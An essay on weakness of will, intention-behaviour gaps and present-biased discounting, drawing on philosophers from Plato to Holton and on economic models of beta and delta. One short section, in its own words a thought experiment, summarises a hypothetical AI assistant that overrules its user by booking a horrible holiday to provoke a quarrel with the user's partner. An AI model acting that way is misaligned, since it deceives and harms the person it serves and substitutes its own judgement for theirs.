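# Akrasia, present bias and the gap between what people aspire to and what they do

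## What people aspire to, plan and do

People often fail to do what they think best. They intend to exercise, save, study or drink less, but when the time comes they do something else, though nothing obvious prevents them. Philosophers since Plato have argued about the starkest form of this failure, akrasia or weakness of will, in which someone freely and intentionally acts against their own current judgement of what is best overall. Economists model present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate costs and rewards. Psychologists measure how often people do what they say they intend to do, and call the shortfall the intention–behaviour gap. These are different things, and an unkept plan need not involve all three.

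Suppose Ana would like to speak Portuguese with her husband's family. On Sunday she decides to study for an hour every evening at eight. At eight on Monday she opens her laptop and watches videos until bedtime, and she does the same on Tuesday. Her aspiration, to speak Portuguese, is the long-run aim that she states and endorses on reflection. Her plan adds what she will do and when, such as studying at eight on Monday. Her wish at the moment of choice is whatever she most feels like doing at eight, and her act is what she then does.

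Any of these can occur without the others. Many people aspire to learn a language and never plan a lesson. Ana might long for the videos and study anyway, or sit down eager to study and spend the hour with a crying child. Whether she is akratic depends on her better judgement at eight o'clock, not on the bare facts alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains that "better judgement" refers only to a person's judgement of which option is better overall, which may be mistaken.

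Psychologists have mostly measured the step from plan to act. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) cites a synthesis of 422 studies in which intentions correlated 0.53 with later behaviour. That is a strong association by the standards of the field, but it means that intentions account for only about 28% of the variation in what people do (0.53 squared). For exercise alone, *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) pooled 92 studies and found a correlation of 0.41. Correlations can also overstate the effect of intentions, because whatever makes a person intend to run may make them run in any case. Sheeran and Webb also report a stricter test, experiments that strengthened people's intentions. In these, a medium-to-large change in intention produced only a small-to-medium change in behaviour (0.36 standard deviations).

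*Implementation intentions* (Prestwich, 2015) describes a review of studies on exercise, condom use and cancer screening. In the median study, about half of the people who intended to act did so and 47% did not, while only 7% of those who intended not to act did so anyway. The gap between intention and action therefore consists almost entirely of people who intend to act and don't.

### Wanting, and wanting to want

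Ana wants to watch videos and also wants to study, so it is not very useful to say that she did what she wanted. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt provides better terms in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something or not to do it. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain desire. Frankfurt uses "will" only for the first-order desire that actually moves a person to act.

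A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving for the drug, so as to understand them better, but wants it to stay unsatisfied. Ana, by contrast, wants her desire to study to be the one that moves her at eight o'clock. Frankfurt calls this kind of desire a second-order volition. His own example is a man who wants to be motivated by his desire to concentrate on his work. The man must already have some desire to concentrate in order to want it to motivate him. But he may still not get what he wants, because he may act on a different desire when the time comes.

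Having a second-order desire differs from acting on it, because its object is another desire and people act on first-order desires. Wanting a stronger desire to study does not make that desire stronger. Frankfurt illustrates this with two drug addicts who have the same physiological condition. The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain. He wants the desire to refrain to prevail, but he loses the struggle every time. He can sensibly say that the force that moves him is not his own. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may also have conflicting desires and may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he does not care which desire moves him. Frankfurt later adds a willing addict, who is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it faded.

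Addiction is a misleading model for an evening of videos in one respect, because Frankfurt stipulates that his addicts cannot resist, and Ana could close the laptop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes J. L. Austin on a diner at High Table who takes two portions of ice cream without losing control. Austin's remark that people often succumb "with calm and even with finesse" fits Ana better. Her conflict still has the same structure as the addict's, since both side with one of their own desires and act on another.

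Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects that second-order desires are simply more desires, so it is unclear why Ana's should count as her own side of the conflict. They add to the number of competing desires without giving any of them special standing, and a person might be as indifferent to their second-order desires as the wanton is to first-order ones. Frankfurt had foreseen a regress to ever higher orders of desire and replied that a decisive commitment to one desire ends it. Watson finds this either arbitrary or an admission that commitment, rather than the hierarchy, makes a desire the person's own. He instead distinguishes wanting something from valuing it, where a person's values are the ends and principles they would, in a cool and honest moment, defend as part of a good life. On this account, Ana starts from the judgement that Portuguese is worth learning, rather than from inspecting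 her desires, and for that reason wants her desire to study to win.

Watson seems to be right about which comes first in a case like hers. Frankfurt allows that people can form second-order volitions capriciously. So the fact that an aspiration is a desire about other desires does not show that it deserves to prevail over them, and it needs some other justification.

### What people choose and what they say

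An outsider could try to learn what Ana wants by watching her or asking her. A preference inferred from a person's choices is called a revealed preference, and one the person reports is called a stated preference. On Monday evening, Ana's revealed preference is for videos and her stated preference is for Portuguese.

Economists long trusted evidence of what people do over what they say. One reason is that saying something doesn't commit anyone to doing it. The economist Jayson Lusk, in *Hypothetical bias*, gives the standard finding that people say in surveys they would pay about two and a half times what they do pay when real money is at stake. Another reason, given in VoxEU's *Reported preference versus revealed preference*, is that the most accurate way to learn how people respond to a policy is to observe how they responded. A third was the professional creed that economics is about what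 people do and not about what they say or believe. Caplan, in *Behaviorism in Economics*, argues that the boom in survey research has ended that rule. He doubts it was ever justified, since anyone can tell by introspection that beliefs affect behaviour.

There is still good reason to doubt what people say they will do. *Expressing intentions is not climate action* (Dablander, Lange and colleagues, 2025) points out that a study reporting that certain interventions "motivate action" on climate change had measured the intentions of its nearly 8,000 participants, but not their actual behaviour. Yet people can describe their own conduct fairly accurately. Jonathan Parker and Nicholas Souleles compared what consumers said they did with a payout with what they actually did, and according to MIT Sloan the results largely agreed, although the exact dollar amounts people reported were unreliable. Reporting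 what one does with money is easier than reporting what one will do every evening until spring, so this is only modest support for taking Ana at her word.

The trouble with revealed preference comes from inferring what is good for people from what they choose. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain a person's observed actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. Economists usually assume that the two coincide, and often this is harmless. A child who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, for example, has shown which she likes. But choices also reflect confusion, inattention, passivity and impulse. The paper lists five circumstances in which economists should be wary of the assumption: the person accepted a default without choosing, the problem was complex,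 the person had little experience of it, somebody was marketing one of the options, or the costs and benefits fell at different times.

Whether employees save for retirement can depend heavily on how they are asked to join a plan. Laibson (2010) gives rough participation rates for a typical American firm's pension plan after a year of employment. About 40% of employees join when they must take the initiative, 50% when they only have to tick a box, 70% when the firm asks everyone to choose, and 90% when it enrols everyone who does not object. Each figure is a revealed preference, but they cannot all be what the workforce really wants. One person's choices can also conflict over time. Someone who chooses on Sunday to study on Monday, and on Monday chooses not to, has revealed two conflicting preferences, and we cannot tell from the choices alone which to believe.

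Frankfurt's addicts show the limitation even more clearly. The unwilling addict, the wanton and the willing addict all take the drug every time. Someone who recorded only their consumption would ascribe the same preference to all three, and would miss what the unwilling addict cares about most, which is that he does not want to act on his desire for the drug.

### An AI that follows momentary choices

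Suppose Ana now has a capable assistant that is "an AI that follows momentary choices", meaning that it treats whatever she picks, asks for or approves at each moment as what she wants. If she asks for a study plan on Sunday, it helps with her aspiration by writing a good one. If she asks for something funny to watch at eight on Monday, it probably finds something funnier than she would have found alone. Both responses succeed by the assistant's standard, even though Ana has not learned any Portuguese.

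Much work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, treats "what the human wants" as a single thing. The essay *The self-unalignment problem* instead models a person as a set of parts with different goals, plus some process that turns those goals into action. An AI can respond to this in two ways, and few people would want an assistant that did either. It can align itself with the output of the process, meaning what the person does or requests, but then it will neglect some of the parts. For example, an AI told to make its user more productive might get the user to care less about friends, family and art. Or the AI can try to serve the parts directly and overrule the output. In the essay's example, a user asks for help choosing a holiday with his or her partner, and the AI, having concluded that the user would on reflection prefer to separate, books somewhere horrible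 to provoke a quarrel.

If people want to become better, an AI that satisfies their wants might help them do so, or it might serve their momentary wants instead. Which of these happens depends a good deal on why Ana watched the videos.

### Five explanations of the same evening

The simplest explanation is temptation. Ana thought on Sunday that studying was better, will think so again at bedtime, and may even think so at eight, but the videos are right there and speaking Portuguese is a year away. If temptation is the cause, her ranking of studying and watching videos should depend on how near the videos are, and she should be willing to accept some restriction on her later choices, such as a program that blocks the site.

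Misprediction is an error about oneself, as when Ana believed on Sunday that she would feel like studying on Monday and then didn't. It often occurs together with temptation, but people can also know in advance that they will be tempted. Evidence for misprediction has to come from comparing people's forecasts with what they do, or from finding people who pay for things they then don't use.

Or she may have changed her mind. Perhaps she learned on Monday morning that her husband's family speaks good English. Then she hasn't failed, because her old plan no longer has a point. This happens more than the head counts suggest, because a researcher who asks about intentions in January and about exercise in June will count everyone who reconsidered in February as a failure. *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which about half of the variation in people's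 intentions to be active lay within the same person over time, and another, of daily intentions, in which the share was 71%. Such a shift is not always a considered change of mind. Watson notes that a desire can colour a person's evaluation for as long as it lasts, so that the thing desired looks worthwhile only then. An observer, and perhaps the person herself, would find that hard to tell from a sincere revision.

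The aspiration may never have been sincere. Ana may have said that she wanted to learn Portuguese because people who marry into a Portuguese family are supposed to say so. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that many apparent cases of weakness were like this, since someone who says "I ought to" but does not act may only be reporting what other people would say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that people pay lip service to standards they do not hold, but finds it very doubtful that this explains all seeming weakness. If Ana's aspiration was for show, we would expect her to feel little regret and to turn down help that would make her study.

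Finally, obstacles can keep people from acting. Ana may have worked until nine, lacked a teacher, or forgotten. Participants interviewed for *Evaluating changes and predictors of intention to act on health* (2026), a study of a programme to promote health in urban development, said they had not acted because they had conflicting priorities, the action turned out to be a whole project in itself, or they forgot. People have an interest in giving such excuses, so their testimony is weak evidence on its own. A better test is to remove the obstacle and see whether they act.

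Some of the measured gap comes from bad measurement. Jekauc and colleagues complain that researchers ask whether people intend to "exercise regularly" over six months and then count minutes of activity in a single week. A person might do everything they intended and still be recorded as having failed.

Whether Ana's assistant serves her well depends on why she didn't study. If obstacles stopped her, an assistant that does as she asks may be what she needs, since it can teach her at any hour and fit the lesson into ten minutes. If she changed her mind or never meant to study, giving her the videos respects her. If her forecast on Sunday was wrong, more realistic planning might fix that. Temptation is the case to worry about, because the assistant keeps getting better at supplying what she would have asked it on Sunday to keep from her.

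## Akrasia, weakness of will and changing one's mind

Suppose temptation did keep Ana from studying Portuguese. She may have thought all evening that studying was the better choice and watched videos anyway. Or, once the laptop was open, an evening off may have come to seem sensible, and she returned to her old opinion only at bedtime. She was akratic only if she acted against a judgement she still held. Most people assume that this happens all the time, but many philosophers have denied that it is possible, and their arguments are better than one might expect.

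### Socrates and Aristotle

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates attacks the common claim that people often know what is best and could do it, but do something else because pleasure overcomes them. He first asks why people call overindulgence in food, drink or sex bad. They must answer that it leads to disease and poverty later, since they have no complaint against the pleasure itself. Similarly, they call surgery and military service good, though painful, because health and safety follow. So they seem to have no standard of good and bad except pleasure and pain.

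Socrates then argues that if "pleasure" and "good" name the same thing, the common saying becomes that a man does what is bad, knowing it to be bad, because the good overcomes him, which sounds ridiculous. Socrates can make sense of this only as the man accepting a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good, which means he must have misjudged the amounts. He compares the mistake to one of eyesight, since the same object looks larger when near than when distant. An art of measurement would correct for the distance. Socrates concludes that being "overcome by pleasure" is ignorance, and that nobody who knows or even believes that a better course is open to them will carry on with a worse one.

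Wolfsdorf (2020), in *The Ridiculousness of Being Overcome by Pleasure*, reads this as a reductio, an argument that derives an absurdity from the opponent's own view. That view includes the hedonism that Socrates has just persuaded ordinary people to accept, so someone who thinks that honesty or friendship is good apart from any pleasure can refuse the swap. But even a hedonist need not accept the conclusion. Socrates assumes that a false appearance loses its power once a person has measured correctly, but visual appearances often persist. A distant lorry still looks small to a driver who knows it is enormous. If a near pleasure can still look large to someone who has measured it correctly, it may still attract her too.

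In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle treats akrasia as real and common, and distinguishes it from vice. The intemperate person deliberately chooses to pursue excessive pleasures, and is incurable because he sees nothing to regret. The akratic person knows what sort of thing he is doing and feels remorse. Aristotle compares vice to a chronic disease such as consumption, and akrasia to epilepsy, which is intermittent.

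Aristotle also describes two forms of akrasia. Weak people deliberate and reach a conclusion, then fail to stand by it because of some emotion. Impetuous people, who tend to be quick or excitable, follow the emotion without deliberating. He thinks people who see temptation coming and rouse themselves beforehand can escape it, much as people who tickle first do not get tickled. Weak people fit the modern definition of akrasia well, but impetuous people fit it badly because, without deliberating, they may have no view at that moment about what is better overall. If Ana's first video starts before she has thought about Portuguese, she is impetuous in Aristotle's sense but perhaps not akratic in the strict sense.

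Aristotle does concede something to Socrates. He compares the akratic's knowledge to that of a person who is asleep, mad or drunk, who may recite the right words without properly grasping their meaning. On this account, passion overcomes knowledge that the person has but is not fully using, and it is unclear how far this differs from Socrates' view.

### Hare's argument that we do what we think we ought

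R. M. Hare reached Socrates' conclusion without any hedonism. His argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, runs as follows for Ana:

1. The function of a judgement like "I ought to study" is to guide conduct.
2. It cannot do this unless an answer to "What shall I do?" follows from it.
3. Only a command to oneself, "Let me study", answers that question.
4. Anyone who assents to a judgement must assent to what it entails, so if Ana sincerely thinks she ought to study, she assents to "Let me study".
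5. To assent sincerely to a command addressed to oneself is to carry it out, provided the time has come and one is able to.

Hare holds that, by definition, people do what they think they ought to do if they can. So if Ana can study at eight and doesn't, she does not really think that she ought to. This is a stronger claim than that actions are good evidence of what people think. When someone appears to be an exception, Hare says that either she could not help it, like Medea overcome by her passions, or she only says she ought to act differently and doesn't really think so. Austin's diner, who takes a second portion of ice cream, seems to fit neither description.

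Most readers will want to reject the fifth step, since a person can surely tell herself to do something and not do it. Hare replies that if judgements about what is best had no special tie to action, acting against them would be no odder than thinking one stone the roundest nearby and picking up another. The philosopher Michael Bratman similarly argues that, without that tie, deliberating about what is best would matter to action only for people who care about what is best, just as deliberating about what is chic matters only for people who care about being chic.

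This is a fair challenge, because akrasia does seem odd in a way that picking up the wrong stone does not. But there are views between Hare's and the one he warns against. Michael Smith, for example, holds that someone who judges an act better will either be motivated to do it or be irrational. On this weaker principle, people can fail to act on their judgement, but the failure is a fault in them.

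### Davidson's solution and Sam's wine

Donald Davidson tried to find such a middle position in a 1970 paper that set the terms for most later work. He calls akratic action "incontinent", and says that a person acts incontinently in doing *b* if and only if

- (a) she does *b* intentionally,
- (b) she believes that another action, *a*, is open to her, and
- (c) she judges that, all things considered, it would be better to do *a* than *b*.

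Davidson was certain that people do such things. He also found two principles very plausible, and together they seem to imply that nobody does.

- **P1.** If someone wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes herself free to do either, then she will do *a* if she intentionally does one of them.
- **P2.** If someone judges that it would be better to do *a* than *b*, then she wants to do *a* more than *b*.

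Suppose Ana believes she is free to study (*a*) or watch videos (*b*), and judges that studying would be better. By P2, she wants to study more than she wants to watch videos. By P1, if she intentionally does one of them, she studies. So Ana never intentionally watches videos while judging that it would be better to study.

Davidson's solution depends on the words "all things considered", which appear in condition (c) but not in P2. When Ana deliberates, she begins with judgements like "in light of how tired I am, watching is better" and "in light of my husband's family, studying is better". Each relates the options to a reason. They do not contradict each other, and neither settles what to do. Ana can then judge that, in light of every reason she thinks relevant, studying is better. Davidson holds that even this judgement is relative to her reasons. Concluding without qualification that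 studying is better is a further step, and P2 applies only to this unqualified, or "all-out", judgement.

The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* compares Davidson's akratic to Hercule Poirot, who may observe that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard did it. She likewise judges that her reasons favour studying without drawing the all-out conclusion that studying is better. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Weakness of Will*, she instead draws the all-out conclusion that watching videos is better, since she intends to watch them and Davidson came to identify intentions with all-out judgements. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that she might reach this conclusion by relying on only some of her reasons, as a person eating cake may act on how delicious it is and leave out what it will do to their health.

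Ana has not contradicted herself, because the two judgements are of different kinds. But she has violated Davidson's principle of continence, that people should do what they judge best given all the relevant reasons available to them. She has a reason to watch videos, which is that they are fun, but by her own judgement she has no reason to watch them rather than study. Akrasia is therefore possible but always irrational, and the akratic person cannot make sense of her own behaviour.

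Bratman's example of the drinker Sam seems to show that this ingenious solution does not cover every case. Sam is depressed and well into a bottle of wine, although he has to be up early with a clear head. A friend points out that his reasons for abstaining are plainly stronger, and asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam replies that he is not so stupid as to think that: "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." Unlike Poirot, who stops short of a conclusion, Sam concludes that abstaining is better and drinks anyway, which is impossible according to P1 and P2.

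A defender of Davidson could say that Sam is wrong about his own mind, and that his drinking shows he has not really drawn the conclusion. But this repeats Hare's argument, and its only support is the theory that Sam's case calls into question. Tenenbaum (2009) notes that many philosophers reject Davidson's claim that the weak-willed person judges outright that the worse act is better. They seem to be right, and if so, P1 or P2 must be rejected.

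### When a want is stronger than its object is good

Alfred Mele in effect gives up P2. He holds that how strongly a person wants something may not match how they evaluate it. One cause is that rewards close at hand attract people more than their considered value warrants. This keeps Socrates' most convincing point, that nearness distorts, but the distortion need not affect the person's beliefs. Ana can measure the value of her options correctly and still feel more drawn to the videos.

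Julia Haas, in The Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, suggests one way this could happen. She cites research indicating that the mind has at least three systems for making choices: hardwired reactions, habits and deliberation. The system most likely to predict accurately in the situation takes charge, even if another assigns more value to its preferred option. Davidson's example was a man in bed who remembers that he has not brushed his teeth, judges that it would be better to stay put and sleep, and gets up to brush them anyway. Haas explains that habit is in charge here because it has usually been reliable in this setting. It is harder to say whether the man's trip to the bathroom is fully free and intentional.

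The same doubt arises about Mele's view more generally. If a want can overpower a person's judgement, it is unclear how akrasia differs from compulsion. Gary Watson raised this problem in 1977, and Christine Tappolet's encyclopedia entry *Weakness of Will* sets out his argument. Watson asks why an akratic person did not resist. If she chose not to, or thought that trying harder was not worth the effort, she changed her mind about what to do rather than acting against her judgement. He concludes that she could not have resisted. In his view, we blame weak people but not compulsive ones because ordinary self-control would have been enough for the weak to resist, and they ought to have developed it.

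Watson assumes that if a person was able to resist, some reason of hers must explain why she didn't. But people can fail at things they are able to do without having a reason to fail, as when a good pianist strikes a wrong note. According to Michael Smith, the weak person has the capacity to bring her desires into line with her judgement but does not exercise it, whereas the compulsive person lacks that capacity. Tappolet rightly asks what explains the weak person's failure to exercise it. Tiredness and the nearness of the reward are possible explanations, neither of which would make Ana an addict.

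### Weakness of will as a broken resolution

So far "akrasia" and "weakness of will" have meant the same thing, as they did for Davidson. In 1999 Richard Holton argued that they are different, because what people ordinarily call weakness of will is a failure to stick to one's plans. But a person can change her plans without being weak, for example if she means to run five miles in the evening and breaks her leg that morning. Holton therefore looks at resolutions, the intentions that people form in advance to withstand a temptation they expect to feel. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* defines weakness of will as the unreasonable revision of a resolution in response to the very inclinations it was meant to defeat.

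The definition covers a kind of weakness that the traditional account misses. Yao (2017), in *Strong-willed Akrasia*, describes a person who has decided against a second helping of ice cream but keeps thinking about the freezer. She recalls that she skipped a helping last week and decides that she deserves this one. By the time she eats it, she thinks it best to eat it, so she is not akratic, but she is a very clear example of weakness. Yao also describes the reverse case, in which someone in a foul mood works out the worst thing to do and then does it with great determination. This person is akratic but does not look weak.

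Holton's claim about ordinary usage fared less well. Mele surveyed people and argued that the everyday notion covers both acting against one's judgement of what is best and acting against one's plan. Holton then ran further experiments with Joshua May, and they concluded in *What in the world is weakness of will?* (2010) that neither Holton's earlier account nor Mele's was quite right. People are more inclined to speak of weakness of will when someone acts against their own judgement or breaks a resolution, but neither is enough by itself, and it also matters whether people think the act is morally good or bad. The ordinary notion appears to be a loose cluster with no strict definition. Acting against one's judgement and breaking a resolution are still different failures, even if people use the same phrase for both.

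*Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* (2019) draws on Aristotle to argue that akrasia is more basic than weakness of will, because a resolution is an attempt to deal with akrasia and a broken resolution is a failed attempt. The argument has some force, since few people would make resolutions if they could count on doing what they thought best at the time. But a resolution also guards against a change in that judgement. Holton thinks that temptation often shifts people's judgement of what is best, and that a resolution can block the shift because it comes with a second intention, not to let the temptation change one's mind. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can wear away the second intention as easily as the first.

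Alison McIntyre uses Holton's account to compare two people who break the same resolution. One, the akratic, still thinks she ought to have kept it, while the other persuades herself that it was not so important after all. McIntyre thinks the akratic is, if anything, the more rational of the two. Both have tried to manage themselves and failed, but the akratic has at least kept a clear view of her reasons, which McIntyre calls "a modest accomplishment". If akrasia were the paradigm of irrationality, the person who rationalises would count as more rational, because her judgement now agrees with her action, and people would have a perverse incentive to make excuses.

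### When the better judgement is the mistake

A person's better judgement can be mistaken, although Davidson took it for granted that anyone who acts against it goes wrong. In a case that McIntyre takes from Jonathan Bennett, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but cannot bring himself to do it. Huck's judgement rests mainly on what he takes to be Miss Watson's property rights and leaves out much that matters, including his affection for Jim, so he does better by not acting on it.

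The philosopher Arpaly gives a more everyday example. Emily has always thought that she should get a doctorate in chemistry. Whenever she reconsiders, she discounts how restless, sad and unmotivated she is, and concludes that she should carry on. But her talents are not suited to chemistry, and the people who thrive in the programme are very different from her. One day she quits on impulse, against her better judgement. Arpaly writes that an agent's best judgement "is just another belief". Arpaly thinks that Emily acts rationally, even though Emily cannot explain why, because quitting fits more of her beliefs and desires as a whole than staying does.

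According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, traditionalists reply that the merits of quitting are irrelevant. Emily believes that the balance of reasons favours staying but disregards that conclusion, so her reasoning is faulty even if quitting is the right choice.

Both sides seem to be right about something, since one is assessing what Emily did and the other how she decided to do it. A student who makes two errors that cancel out gets the right answer but has still calculated badly. The traditional reply, however, gives us no reason to wish that Emily had stayed in chemistry. If we know only that someone acted against her better judgement, we know that she was conflicted but not which side of the conflict was mistaken. If Ana dreads every lesson, her dread may be a temptation to resist or a sign that she has set herself the wrong task.

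### Four cases

The accounts differ most clearly in what they imply about particular people. The smoker and the thirsty man below come from the debate over Holton's view. The runner resolved on Monday to run at six on Tuesday, expecting to feel lazy, and does feel lazy then.

| Case | What an observer sees | Akratic? | Weak-willed on Holton's 1999 account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smoker thinks it best to quit but has never resolved to | She smokes | Yes | No, she has no resolution to break |
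| A runner decides at six, because she feels lazy, that it is best not to run after all | She stays at home | No | Yes |
| A runner goes on thinking at six that she should run | She stays at home | Yes | Yes |
| A man resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like, and gives up after one | He drinks | Only if he still thinks it best to hold out | No, giving up is reasonable |

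On Mele's either-or account, the smoker and both runners are weak-willed, which seems sensible. The man without water is the hardest to place. Holton says the fault would lie with someone who persisted. McIntyre sees a small blemish in his giving up, since his attempt to manage himself failed, but thinks it would be far worse to stick to such a silly resolution whatever the consequences. Yao objects to judging whether someone was weak by whether the resolution was good. She thinks strength of will resembles efficiency, which people can show in pursuing bad ends as well as good ones. On that view, the man could show real strength of will by holding out, even though it would be foolish to do so.

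The two runners matter most for anyone who studies behaviour. Both made the same resolution and both stay at home, so a fitness tracker would produce the same record for each. Only one of them is akratic, and the difference lies entirely in what she thought at six o'clock, which a record of behaviour rarely includes. Adding a runner's Monday resolution would show that she broke it, but not whether she still believed in it when she did. Learning that she felt regret on Wednesday wouldn't help much either, because a person may regret a lapse whether she kept her judgement throughout or lost it at six and recovered it by morning. A researcher would have to ask her at the time, and even then she might say what she thought a runner ought to say.

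If Holton is right that temptation often shifts judgement, many people who seem to act against their better judgement have briefly stopped holding it, and akrasia in the strict sense may be less common than the number of unkept plans suggests. Nora Heinzelmann, also writing for The Brains Blog, points out that the standard economic models of impatience can describe only this sort of change. They treat what a person chooses, prefers and values as the same thing, so they cannot represent a diner who orders dessert while sincerely telling her friends that a good night's sleep would be better. They can represent a diner who prefers the sleep in the afternoon and the dessert once dinner arrives, because that requires knowing only what she would choose at each time, which economists can observe without settling what she believed.

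## Present bias: why preferences reverse as a reward comes near

If the diner who switches from sleep to dessert has learned nothing new since the afternoon, her preferences are time-inconsistent, because her ranking depends on when she is asked. Impatience alone cannot explain the switch, since an impatient person may prefer the dessert all day. The ranking changes only if the dessert gains value faster than the sleep as both come nearer.

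### Why steady discounting never reverses a ranking

Economists have long used a model called exponential discounting, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937. A person multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor, δ (delta), for every period she has to wait. If δ is 0.9 per day, a reward worth 100 on arrival is worth 90 a day ahead, 81 two days ahead and 72.9 three days ahead. In general, a reward of A after a delay of D periods is now worth

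V = A × δ^D

Suppose someone can have either 50 on day 10 or 100 on day 13, where the numbers measure enjoyment rather than money. If δ is 0.9, she prefers the 100, because on day 10 it is still worth 72.9 to her. If she chooses on day 0 instead, she discounts both rewards by a further ten days, which multiplies both by the same number and so cannot change which is larger. If δ is 0.7, the 100 is worth only 34.3 on day 10, so she takes the 50 whenever she chooses.

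Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, argued that if people weigh rewards by how far off they are, their plans stay consistent only if they discount at a constant rate (exponential discounting). Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, add that other patterns can be consistent too, provided that a person gives each date the same relative weight whenever she is asked. For example, a bride may care twice as much about her wedding day as about the days around it. This is not exponential discounting, but her plans stay consistent because she gives the day the same relative weight in March as in May.

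So we can't infer from a measure of people's patience how often they give in to temptation, as Cheung (2024) stresses in *Time Preference*. Someone whose δ is 0.7 makes short-sighted plans and carries them out.

### Curves that cross

Psychologists generally prefer a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply over the first stretch of delay and then flattens out. The psychiatrist George Ainslie, who studied impulsive choice in pigeons as well as people, made it a well-known explanation of temptation. In its simplest form it is

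V = A / (1 + kD)

where k determines how steeply value falls with delay. If k is 1 per day, the choice between 50 on day 10 and 100 on day 13 depends on when the person makes it.

| Day of choice | Value of 50 on day 10 | Value of 100 on day 13 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 4.5 | 7.1 | The 100 |
| Day 5 | 8.3 | 11.1 | The 100 |
| Day 8 | 16.7 | 16.7 | Neither |
| Day 9 | 25 | 20 | The 50 |
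| Day 10 | 50 | 25 | The 50 |

The curves cross on day 8, two days before the smaller reward. Until then she means to wait, and after that she wants the 50. Her preference reverses because the three extra days make a bigger proportional difference when the wait is short. On day 0 they raise the bottom of the fraction from 11 to 14, but on day 10 they raise it from 1 to 4. A k of 1 per day is very steep and serves only to keep the arithmetic simple. Even at that rate, she would still wait on day 10 if the later reward were worth more than 200.

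Early evidence for such curves came from asking people how much money they would want in return for waiting. Ericson and Laibson report that Richard Thaler's respondents in 1981 required a median return of 20% to 30% a year for waits of three to five years, but 40% to 345% a year for waits of one month. These rates fit the hyperbola, but they do not establish that anyone's preferences reverse, because Thaler varied how long people had to wait, not when the wait began. People also discount a period more heavily when a researcher divides it into shorter ones, and this tendency alone would make yearly rates fall as waits get longer. Someone with only this tendency would choose between a smaller reward today and a larger one tomorrow just as she would choose between the same rewards on days 30 and 31.

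### Beta and delta

Economists mostly use a simpler formula. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced it in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of later ones, and David Laibson applied it in 1997 to one person at different times. It is known as quasi-hyperbolic discounting:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is how well things go for the person now, u₁ is how well they go in the next period, and so on. As before, δ is the discount factor per period. The new term, β (beta), is a weight applied equally to all future periods. The formula reduces to exponential discounting if β is 1, and the person has a present bias if β is less than 1.

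Suppose someone can have 80 today or 100 tomorrow, and δ is 1, so only β discounts later rewards. If her β is 0.75, the 100 counts for only 75, and she takes the 80. If she makes the same choice a month ahead, β reduces both rewards, the 80 to 60 and the 100 to 75, so she chooses the 100. Someone with a β of 0.938 values tomorrow's 100 at 93.8 and chooses it both times. She is also present-biased, but this choice reverses only if β is below 0.8.

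The same arithmetic applies to Ana. Suppose an hour of Portuguese takes 8 units of effort and lost entertainment, and brings her 10 units of later benefits. On Sunday, Monday's lesson and its benefits are both in the future, so β reduces both amounts. With β at 0.75, the lesson is worth 0.75 × (10 − 8), or 1.5, and she plans to study. At eight on Monday, the effort and lost entertainment are immediate, so β reduces only the benefits. The lesson is now worth 7.5 − 8, or −0.5, and she watches videos.

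O'Donoghue and Rabin, who coined the term "present-biased preferences", give an example in *Doing It Now or Later* that involves only work. They suggest that in February virtually everyone would rather do seven hours of an unpleasant job on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but that when 1 April comes, most people would put it off. If every hour is equally unpleasant, putting it off requires a β below 7/8. They rely on casual observation, so we need measurements of β to know whether most people would do this.

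The two formulas also predict different times for the change of mind. On Ainslie's curve, the person in the table gives up on the larger reward two days before the smaller one is available. In the quasi-hyperbolic model, she keeps to her plan until the smaller reward is available immediately, so the prediction depends on how long "now" lasts, which nobody has settled. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, mention an experiment in which a delay of a few hours substantially reduced present bias. If that is typical, at five o'clock Ana may still want to study, and may change her mind only when she opens the laptop.

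### Measuring beta, and the trouble with money

To measure β, a researcher must compare a choice that involves the present with a similar one that does not. Suppose a person finds $45 today as good as $50 in a month, and $48 in a month as good as $50 in two months. If she values money in proportion to the amount, then 45 = βδ × 50 and 48 = δ × 50. The second equation gives a δ of 0.96 per month, and dividing the first by the second gives a β of 45/48, or about 0.94.

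However, people may not value a reward in proportion to its size. In Cheung's example, someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow may dislike waiting, or may have little use for a second apple. Many economists now ask people to divide a budget between two dates at various rates of exchange, which lets the economists estimate how value changes with the size of a reward, along with β and δ.

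Most experimenters also ask both questions in one session, and assume that in a month the person will feel the same way about an immediate reward as she does now. A more direct test is to return after a month and ask her again about the same two dates. This takes more work, and some participants drop out, but researchers can observe whether people change their minds.

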